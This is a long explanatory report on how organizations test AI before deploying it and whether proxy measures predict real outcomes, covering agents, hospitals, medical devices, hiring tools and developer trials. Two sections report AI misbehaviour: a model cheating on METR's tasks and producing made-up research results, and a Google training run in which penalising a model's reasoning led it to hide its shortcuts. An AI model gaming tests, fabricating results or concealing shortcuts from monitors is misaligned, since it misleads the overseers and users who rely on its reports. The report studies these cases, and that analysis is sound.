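No single number can express the gap between AI performance on checkable tasks and on judgment tasks, because the two have no common scale. On checkable software tasks, the best public models now succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person more than three working days. They design evaluations at around the minimum level that METR's researchers would call adequate. In real research at OpenAI, the tasks they complete dependably are several times shorter than benchmarks suggest, and perhaps tens of times shorter.

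Models' judgment has improved from clearly below METR's bar to around it in about a year, but it may still be falling further behind their performance on checkable work. For example, if the time horizon for checkable work grows tenfold in a year while the one for judgment work doubles, the ratio between them grows fivefold. Naam argues that something like this is happening, because OpenAI's internal 80 percent time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. But four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, and many of the tasks measured are code that engineers can test.

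Epoch AI found that AI progress clearly accelerated from about 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. It warned that its measures came mostly from programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

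The results so far don't support the strong claim that AI cannot learn judgment unless its judgments can be checked automatically. They give even less support to the idea that a high score on checkable work justifies delegating work that can't be checked this way. An organization that wants to use AI for strategy needs evidence of how well AI performs on strategy, and very little of that evidence is public.

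## What organizations check before they deploy

A company that finds little public evidence about AI and strategy could run its own tests or wait until someone else has. In most of the few fields where researchers have studied what adopters do, organizations start using AI before anyone has measured its effect on the outcomes that matter, but they usually say that a person still makes the decision.

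### How builders test their agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build AI agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot with real users. The agents' jobs included preparing insurance approvals for clinicians, helping sales staff with customer care and sorting software incidents.

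Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark. They relied on monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests, in which some users get one version of a system and the rest get another. An A/B test can evaluate a system well, but only once people are already using it. In the survey, only 39 percent of builders compared their agent with the people or older software that did the job before, and 26 percent said no meaningful comparison existed.

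Builders most often relied on people to check the agent's work. Of the 31 who answered this question, 74 percent used human checks, 52 percent used AI judges (models that grade another model's output), and 42 percent used fixed rules. With so few responses, the true share using human checks could be anywhere from about 57 to 86 percent, even if the sample was random.

Having a person check each output is a safeguard, but it doesn't measure how good the agent is. If an agent drafts 1,000 insurance requests and clinicians correct 80 of them, the company still doesn't know how many errors the clinicians missed. To find out, someone would have to recheck a random sample of the approved requests more carefully. Some of the teams did something close to this. They had an AI judge score its confidence in each response, sent the low-confidence responses to experts, and also took a random sample of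 the high-confidence ones.

Even a careful recheck may not reveal whether a request was good. Pan and colleagues report that the team behind the insurance agent learns of some mistakes only when a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money. That team could build a test set from past cases. The obstacle is the time and labor involved, since collecting and labeling the data took months in regulated fields.

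Slow feedback may also affect what people build agents for. Among builders with deployed agents, 80 percent wanted higher productivity and only 12 percent wanted to reduce risk. A team can measure how fast an agent works in an afternoon, but a reduction in risk takes much longer to show. A company can therefore know that its agent is ten times faster than its staff without knowing whether the agent's work is as good.

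These builders did limit what their agents could do on their own. About two thirds of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and nearly half took fewer than five. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them, so an engineer had to carry out whatever they suggested. About half served the organization's own employees, where mistakes do less damage. The agents were assisting people, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organizations will hold back from delegating work to systems they can't rely on.

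The sample probably makes builders look more careful than they are. Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts, and a team that had shipped an agent carelessly would have had less reason to agree to an interview. The researchers warn against reading their percentages as estimates for all agents. Agents have also become much more capable since 2025, so builders may now let them run for longer.

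### Letting a test replace approval

A company moves from assistance to delegation when it lets an AI agent's change go live because the change passed an automatic test. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) uses surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat to report how many companies say they allow this. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, the share that already allowed it or planned to within a year fell from 75 percent in July 2026 to 56 percent in August. In August, 32 percent already allowed it, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

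Nobody knows what caused the drop. VentureBeat's August survey covered 140 self-selected readers and panel members, a separate group from July's. More of them had the final say on buying AI, but the drop also appeared within that group, from 88 to 61 percent. Over the same month, reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent. Companies rarely change their tools that quickly, so at least part of both changes more likely came from respondents echoing others' answers or from a different mix of companies.

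Bad experiences may have made some companies more cautious. Of the respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61 percent had seen at least one feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year. That figure is compatible with tests that are right most of the time. If a company releases 20 features a year, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing after it passes, the chance of at least one such failure is 64 percent.

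Most changes of this kind are to software, which is easier to check than advice. A company that won't approve a change to its website based on a test alone has even less reason to approve a market entry that way. But the survey contains no evidence about how often companies delegate decisions like that.

### Hospitals

Hospitals use AI for medical judgments, and the American Hospital Association surveys them about it every year. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) analyzes the answers about predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of returning to the hospital. In 2024, 71 percent of US hospitals had such models in their electronic health records. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63 percent in 2023 to 71 percent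 in 2024, and the share that tested all or most for bias rose from 44 to 57 percent.

A hospital can test this kind of model before deploying it by running it on last year's patients, with their outcomes hidden, and comparing the predictions with the records. This is the same method as the trial with fifty past market entries, but a hospital has thousands of cases. A hospital that hasn't done this has a workable test available and hasn't used it.

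The survey can't show how often hospitals skip this step, because they reported whether they tested their models but not whether they did so before using them. Another 15 percent didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, even though the AHA wanted answers from the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, summarizing an earlier analysis, reports that better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that got models from outside developers.

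Hospitals that test thoroughly seem to adopt new AI slightly later. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) compared hospitals that already had generative AI in their records in 2024 with hospitals that planned to add it within a year. The survey covered three checks of predictive models: for accuracy, for bias, and again after installation. Hospitals that did all three for most of their models were 12 percentage points less likely to be in the earlier group than hospitals that did only one.

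That is some evidence that careful adopters wait, but the hospitals that did no checks were also less likely to be early adopters. More than half of them had no plans to adopt it within a year, perhaps because they lacked the staff or money for either AI or testing. The software supplier seemed to matter more. Hospitals that got their predictive AI from their health-records supplier were 22 percentage points more likely to be early adopters than hospitals that got it only elsewhere. Everson and colleagues suggest that suppliers and money may drive adoption more than a hospital's ability to test what it buys.

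Generative AI then spread even faster than the hospitals had planned. Richwine, Everson and Nong found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) that 61 percent of hospitals had it in their health record systems in 2025, up from 31.5 percent the year before. The most common use was drafting notes from recordings of appointments, and a doctor who was in the room can correct such a note in a minute. Counting tools outside the record systems, 73 percent of hospitals used generative AI this way.

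But 54 percent of hospitals used some kind of AI to support clinical decisions, and 41 percent used it to recommend treatments. These uses are harder to check because nobody sees how a different treatment would have gone. Everson and colleagues say the science of ensuring that generative tools are valid and safe is still emerging. So for some of these uses, a hospital that wanted to test first might not have found a valid test.

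### Medical devices

Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI medical devices in the United States, so they must provide evidence before deployment. Most of that evidence is about something easier to measure than benefit to patients.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial, and only 3 to a study of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to the hospital. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, which may never have had a rigorous trial either.

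The true numbers are probably higher. The researchers searched for publications automatically and took trial registrations from links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed trials that appeared in neither place. Some kinds of device have better evidence than others. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers tools that analyze images of the eye. It lists one product with a randomized trial and several more with prospective studies, which follow new patients instead of reusing old records.

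Tests of accuracy are much more common. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 AI devices when the FDA cleared them. That count comes from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which looked only at public FDA documents and acknowledges that companies may have given the agency more information.

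More than half of devices can have a clinical study while almost none have a study of patient outcomes. If a tool finds 95 percent of the brain bleeds in a set of stored scans, that is good evidence that it can find bleeds. But whether patients recover better also depends on how many of those bleeds a radiologist would have found anyway, and on whether an earlier warning changes the treatment. Companies could run trials to find out, as drug companies do, so this is another workable test that hardly anyone has run. Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives, because investors reward companies for getting clearance and insurers often pay for cleared devices without proof that they help.

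This evidence only partly supports Catalini and colleagues' prediction that healthcare firms would pay for expert checking. Device makers pay for tests, but they seem to test only about as much as the regulator requires.

Some faults are discovered only after a device is on sale. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of 950 AI devices were recalled, and that about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, estimated that the recall rate was 39 percent higher for devices with no information about clinical studies than for devices with published studies. But the plausible range ran from 16 percent lower to three and a half times as high, so the data don't show whether devices with less evidence are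 recalled more often.

### Hiring tools

Employers who use AI to screen applicants have less evidence to rely on. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of employers now filter or rank applicants with AI. The paper says it is unclear whether the AI companies offer any guarantee of validity that an outsider could verify.

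Evidence is lacking even though there are known ways to test a hiring method. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) explains that an employer should first define the work and what counts as doing it well, and can then check whether a tool's scores predict good performance. The main American society of workplace psychologists wants AI tools to face the same scrutiny as older ones. For example, a company could have the tool score the original applications of everyone it hired two years ago and compare the scores with how those people have done, though it still wouldn't learn how the people it rejected would have done.

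So a workable test exists for hiring tools too, but it is unclear who has run it. A writer in ERE, a recruiting trade publication, complains that vendors often call their tools "predictive" without publishing evidence for particular jobs or data on long-term performance. This is one person's opinion, not a count. Some vendors may have results that they keep private, but an employer who never sees those results is no better informed than if they didn't exist.

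Castleman and colleagues found a way to test AI résumé screening without waiting to see how hires perform. They had AI write résumés that met all the requirements in real job advertisements, then made a weaker version of each by removing some required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding some preferred qualifications. AI models then chose between two versions. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the best models, picked the better-qualified candidate 96 percent of the time. The extended version of *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* reports that models did worse when the two résumés were similar, and the researchers suspect that such close comparisons are common in real hiring.

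Any sensible screener should pass this test, because one candidate has everything the other has and more. Real applicants usually each have something the other lacks, such as a degree or more experience, and no rule settles which of them will do the job better. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognize qualifications on a résumé, which is fairly weak evidence that it can decide who should get an interview.

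Employers also have a legal reason to test for bias, and may mistake a good result on that test for evidence that the tool works. A tool that picked applicants at random would treat every group equally but be useless for finding qualified applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of public AI systems that people use to assess résumés, found that some models had a limited ability to tell relevant from irrelevant experience. Such a model can look unbiased because it isn't really assessing applicants' qualifications.

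A test for bias can miss disparities in individual positions if it pools the results for all of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the first large study of hiring algorithms in real use. The researchers followed 3.4 million people who applied to 150 employers that used the same vendor's tool. They found no racial disparity large enough to meet the usual legal threshold when they pooled all the vendor's recommendations. But looking at each position separately, they found that 26 percent of Black applicants had applied to one where the tool recommended Black applicants at less than four fifths of the rate for the most-recommended group.

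Suppose, for example, that the tool recommends 60 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20 percent and 40 percent for finance jobs. If each group splits its applications evenly between the two, the tool recommends 40 percent of each group overall. A vendor that ran only the pooled test would find no difference between the groups and would truthfully report that it had checked for one.

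The vendor in this study labels each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and the employer decides what to do next. If a recruiter with 2,000 applications opens only the recommended ones, the tool has in effect rejected everyone else. The employer can then truthfully say that people choose everyone it hires, even though it leaves most rejections to the tool.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

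The line between assistance and delegation was also unclear at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former soldiers. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, then under Elon Musk, had used an AI tool to pick out VA contracts to consider canceling. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, finished the tool's first version on his second day on the job.

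The tool sent a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked it whether the VA could do without the service. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also listed more than a thousand at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that it had flagged internet service for cancellation because Lavingia's instructions were to spare only work that directly supported patient care.

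VA staff could have checked the tool first by judging a random hundred contracts themselves and comparing their answers with the model's, which might have taken a few days. The contract values were available in public databases. But an executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, which left almost no time for this test. Lavingia said that people couldn't do the review by hand in that time.

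Officials and Lavingia say that people reviewed every contract before the VA canceled it, and Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." But earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. Reviews like that would not catch many of a model's mistakes. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since canceled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research, though that doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that nobody could be confident that the VA had properly checked whether the canceled contracts were wasteful.

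### An AI developer's own release

AI developers also decide whether to deploy a system, and they generally test it far more than their customers do, but testing can still be inconclusive. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup, and the measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

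| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

All three methods have problems. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the numbers robust. Nobody had a valid test for this measurement at the time, even though these were software tasks, which are supposed to be easy to check.

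METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of rival models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

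OpenAI went ahead with the launch and disclosed some of the problem. According to Research & Development World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and made-up research results in its published description of the model. A company planning to use the model to write market-entry memos would know to check the sources if it had read that description, but not if it had looked only at the model's benchmark scores.

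### When organizations pull back

Organizations do pull back when results are bad enough. Zillow closed its home-buying business, and manufacturers recall faulty devices, although a recall can mean a software fix rather than a withdrawal. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept using an older model because a newer one broke their agent. Hospitals have also been slower to extend AI to some riskier uses. Chang and colleagues report that among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose 25 percentage points from 2023 to 2024, while the share using it to recommend treatments rose only 2.

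This is good evidence that adopters respond to failures they can see, but much weaker evidence that they wait for proof that a system works before deploying it. Zillow stopped only after resales exposed its mistakes, and the water-filter company would have no comparable sign of a bad memo until its third-year accounts.

More often, an organization checks something easier than the outcome, starts using the AI, and keeps a person in charge of the decision. Adopters seem much more hesitant to delegate decisions to the AI than to use it. This fits the first view's claim that organizations use AI before they measure its performance, and also the second view's claim that people are reluctant to hand over decisions.

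The evidence is strongest for medical devices, because Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to count every device instead of relying on volunteers. Even if they missed nine out of ten studies of patient outcomes, only about 2 percent of devices would have such a study. The evidence is weaker for hospitals and builders of agents, who reported on themselves, and for hiring it mostly concerns what vendors haven't published. None of these surveys covered strategy advice. Directors may check such advice more carefully than employers check a screening tool, since their own company bears the loss if it is wrong, but they have no regulator to satisfy and far fewer past cases to test it on.

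Delegation is probably more common than organizations report. Some employees use AI without telling anyone, and the person responsible for a decision may have little time to make it. If the water-filter company's directors approved nineteen of every twenty AI memos after a quick read, they would still say in a survey that they use AI only as an assistant.

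## Whether early scores predict real outcomes

Organizations that test their AI systems usually test a proxy that is easier to measure than the result they want, as most makers of medical devices do. This is a sensible way to choose a system if the proxy predicts the result. A few researchers have measured both, and the proxy often predicted the result poorly.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell argued similarly in 1976 that test scores may be a good guide to what pupils have learned, but become a worse one when teachers make high scores their goal.

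A proxy can also fail without anyone trying to raise it, because it was never closely related to the outcome. Suppose the water-filter company collects 100 market-entry memos and picks the one its directors score highest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely values spread). The memo's soundness will usually be less exceptional than its score:

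Expected gain in soundness = correlation × gain in score

If the correlation between score and soundness is 0.9, the highest-scoring of 100 memos will be about 2.25 standard deviations sounder than average. If the correlation is 0.2, the gain is only 0.5. Choosing by the weaker score is still better than choosing at random, but it wastes most of the effort of comparing the memos.

Goodhart's law says that selecting for a score can change its correlation with real outcomes. For example, a developer who keeps the memos that directors score highest can end up with more polish but worse advice. A correlation of 0.6 between scores and outcomes for consultants' memos could then be zero or even negative for AI memos.

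By comparing old scores with old outcomes, a company can learn how well its scores have predicted outcomes so far, but not whether they will still do so once a developer trains a system to score well. So a company that validated its scoring method on consultants' memos would need to validate it again on memos by AI, and perhaps again for each new model.

### Business advice in Kenya

The most relevant evidence for the water-filter company comes from small businesses in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 people who ran businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet shops. About half, chosen at random, could ask an AI adviser questions on WhatsApp. The adviser used OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The rest got a standard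 business guide, partly so that both groups would feel they had received help and be equally tempted to report good news.

The researchers asked everyone about their revenue and profit three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began. They could not detect an average effect; their estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. Earlier experiments had found that AI help improved well-defined work, such as writing press releases or answering customers, by about 0.5 standard deviations, so a forecast for whole businesses based on those results would have been much too high.

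But the trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. Incomes varied so much between these businesses that 0.16 standard deviations is a lot of money. Based on the control group's figures in Otis and colleagues' online appendix, the plausible range runs from a fall of roughly 7 percent in revenue and profit to a rise of roughly 19 percent, which most owners would be very pleased with.

The average also combined very different results for different owners. Businesses that had been earning less than the median before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse with the AI adviser, while those that had been earning more may have done about 15 percent better. The gain is less certain than the loss, and its plausible range includes zero.

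*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* finds that the weaker businesses seem to have lost money because of which AI suggestions their owners chose to follow, rather than the questions they asked or the answers they received. The researchers first thought these owners had asked for help with harder problems, but the published version drops that explanation. The appendix gives an imaginary set of suggestions of mixed quality. For example, cutting prices might reduce a business's earnings, while renting new gaming accessories might raise them. An owner who can tell the good suggestions from the bad will gain from the set, but one who can't may lose.

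If this explanation is right, nobody could have used grades of the AI's advice to predict who would benefit, because similar advice had opposite effects. The result also weakens the case for treating assistance as a safeguard, since these owners made every decision themselves and the weaker ones still ended up worse off. The explanation is less certain than the result, though, because the researchers have already changed it once.

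The trial has other limits. Today's models are much better than GPT-4 was in 2023 and may give fewer bad suggestions. The owners also reported their own earnings. Profit after two months is itself a proxy for how a business will be doing in three years, and an owner can raise it for a while by putting off repairs.

Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes a more recent trial with better results. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the Kenyan trial, studied 515 fast-growing startups in a three-month online training program. They told some startups how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Those startups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the others, mainly in product development and strategy, and completed 12 percent more tasks. They were also 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high.

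Here the early measures showed the correct direction of the effect but were a poor guide to its size. Few people would guess from a 12 percent rise in completed tasks that revenue had nearly doubled. Revenue at young companies is also erratic, and one large customer can double it. Because the researchers gave the startups information about where to use AI, the trial doesn't show how good the AI's own strategic advice was.

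### Agreement with experts

Most tests of AI strategy advice measure whether AI agrees with experts, because revenue takes too long to observe. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, tested this agreement on two sets of 60 business models, one written by AI and the other submitted by people to a competition. Several language models and a group of human experts judged both sets, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings.

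The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard says the comparison used "win proportions". If a judge compares one business model with each of the 59 others and prefers it 45 times, its win proportion is 45 ÷ 59, or about 0.76. The researchers could then measure how closely the AI's win proportions followed the experts'.

Doshi and colleagues found that AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased. But when they combined many evaluations from different models, prompts and roles, the AI rankings tended to resemble the experts' rankings.

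A company therefore can't rely on asking a chatbot once whether a plan is good. Asking many times in different ways may give roughly the answer an expert panel would give, which could be useful and cheap. But agreement with experts is a proxy, so it doesn't show that the highest-ranked business models would make the most money.

How much this matters depends on how good the experts are. Suppose the AI's rankings have a correlation of 0.8 with the experts'. The correlation between the AI's rankings and actual success must then lie between these limits:

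Limits = 0.8 × e ± √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − e²))

Here e is the correlation between the experts' rankings and success. If e is 0.9, the AI's correlation with success must be between 0.46 and 0.98, so agreeing with the experts is a good sign. If e is 0.3, the AI's correlation could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81, so its agreement with the experts doesn't show whether it predicts success much better than they do or worse than chance.

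Nobody knows what e is for business models like these. The political experts Tetlock followed made forecasts little better than chance, and research ideas that experts rate highly can disappoint once someone carries them out. Researchers could find out by following the competition entries that became real companies. But many entries never become companies, and the AI models might have read about the ones that succeeded. AI judges also make errors, so researchers would still need this check if AI replaced the experts.

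### Practice problems and exams

Schools can compare a proxy with an outcome much sooner than businesses can. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment in which about 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics and later took an exam without help. Some practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give them the answers. Others used a version that gave hints instead, more like a tutor. A control group practiced without AI.

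KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 percent lower on the exam. Students with the tutor version solved 127 percent more and did no better or worse on the exam.

If students in the control group had solved 40 of 100 practice problems and scored 50 on the exam, these percentages would mean the following:

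| Group | Practice problems solved | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 50 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 59 | about 42 |
| Tutor version | 91 | 50 |

A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would rank the students without AI last, even though they did at least as well as everyone else on the exam. Practice scores are normally a reasonable sign of learning because a student has to understand a problem to solve it. The chatbot let students solve problems they didn't understand, so their practice scores no longer showed how much they had learned.

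The problem extends beyond this trial. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper covered by FutureEd, adds to the evidence that students use AI to avoid the effort that learning requires. But the effects of AI on learning vary widely with how students use it. An AI tutor had a more positive effect in a 2025 experiment by Kestin and colleagues.

The Turkish result somewhat supports Catalini and colleagues' fear that automation will leave firms short of people who can check its output. A junior consultant who writes twice as many memos with AI will look more productive on the firm's measures, but may be learning less about which countries are worth entering. The firm wouldn't find out until it needed that consultant to review a memo alone. The result may not apply as well to consultants, though, because they have more reason to care whether they understand the work than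 teenagers doing math homework do.

### How fast developers feel

People can be badly wrong about how AI affects their speed, even though speed seems like one of the easiest things to measure about AI. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to Dubach's (2026) summary, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, while the programmers believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

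A task that would have taken the developers ten hours without AI would take nearly 12 with it, but feel like about 8. They had immediate feedback, since they knew when they started and finished. But none of them saw how long the same task would have taken both with and without AI, so they had to guess the difference. Perhaps the work felt shorter because it was less tiring. A company that surveys its staff about whether AI saves time is collecting similar guesses.

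The 19 percent figure is uncertain and out of date. METR (2026) gives a range from 2 to 39 percent longer, and believes AI probably speeds these developers up now. It started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. The ten original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

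METR doesn't trust these estimates either, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, which METR attributes partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose developers have 100 tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it would save 20 percent of the total time. If the developers leave 30 of the tasks that AI helps with out of a trial, the measured saving on the remaining 70 would be about 7 percent.

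The trial had other problems. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound and a bad proxy for the real effect.

Organizations that put AI to work first may find it difficult to evaluate later, because an evaluation needs a comparison group and widespread use can remove it. Randomized trials of AI coding help were fairly easy to run while developers were still willing to work without it. If the water-filter company's managers come to depend on AI for every memo, the company may find it hard to get anyone to write one without it.

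Developers did have some idea of where AI would help, even though their sense of how much it helped was unreliable. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the second trial and estimated that AI made developers 6 percent faster overall and 12 percent faster on tasks they had predicted it would shorten substantially.

People also seem to distinguish speed from value. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures are also self-reported, but if they are roughly right, a company that judges AI by speed alone will overestimate what it gains.

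### Health costs and hidden shortcuts

An older case shows how a proxy can mislead even when a system predicts it well. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), the health researcher Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra-care programs. The programs were for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm, which affected millions of people, predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

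The algorithm's designers had a reason for using cost to measure health needs. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is an efficient summary of someone's health needs and is already available in many data sets. Sicker people usually cost more to treat. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

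Suppose two patients are equally ill, but care for one costs $9,000 a year and care for the other, who lives far from a clinic, costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs exactly would get a perfect score and still rank the second patient lower for extra help, so making its predictions more accurate would not fix the problem. The researchers calculated that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

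Nobody had to wait years to discover this, because the patients' records contained signs of uncontrolled illness. The outcome that mattered was available, but the designers used cost because it was convenient. This failure is more hopeful than one that can't be detected until a company's accounts arrive three years later, since anyone with access to the records could have checked.

Google has described a proxy that stopped working during training. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

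During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If these figures all describe the same shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run where the grading process had no access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to leave more of them unmentioned. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

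Google noticed the problem because it could look at the solutions as well as the reasoning. With a market-entry memo, there may be only the reasoning to look at. If a developer trained a model to stop writing memos that sound overconfident, the directors would see more cautious memos but couldn't tell for years whether the forecasts had become more accurate.

### When a proxy holds

A proxy is most likely to predict an outcome when nobody can raise the proxy without also improving the outcome. For example, a student who solves a problem alone, on paper and in front of a teacher, has probably learned something. A proxy is also more likely to predict the outcome when little can intervene between them. In the Kenyan trial, an owner had to choose a suggestion and carry it out before it could affect profit, and either step could go wrong.

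Some organizations can measure real outcomes directly instead of relying on a proxy. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomized experiments at an online retailer, involving millions of users and products, that measured the effect of AI on sales. A retailer can run such an experiment because it has many customers and they decide quickly. The paper describes these effects as short-term, so a company would still have to check separately whether customers come back.

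The table compares the proxies with the outcomes.

| Study | Proxy | Outcome | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan trial, Otis and colleagues | Content of the AI's advice | Revenue and profit over two months | No: similar advice, but weaker businesses lost and stronger ones may have gained |
| Startup trial, Kim, Kim and Koning | Tasks completed | Paying customers and revenue | In direction, but revenue rose far more |
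| Business models, Doshi and colleagues | Agreement with experts | Success of the business | Unknown: nobody measured success |
| Mathematics practice, Bastani and colleagues | Practice problems solved | Exam without AI | No: lower exam scores with the chatbot, no gain with the tutor version |
| Programming in early 2025, METR | Developers' sense of their speed | Measured time | No: they felt faster and were slower |
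| Programming in late 2025, TFD | Developers' predictions of where AI would help | Measured time | Partly: AI helped more on those tasks |
| Extra health care, Obermeyer and colleagues | Cost of care | Illness | Not across racial groups |
| Shortcuts in training, Google | Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | No: mentions fell as the signs increased |

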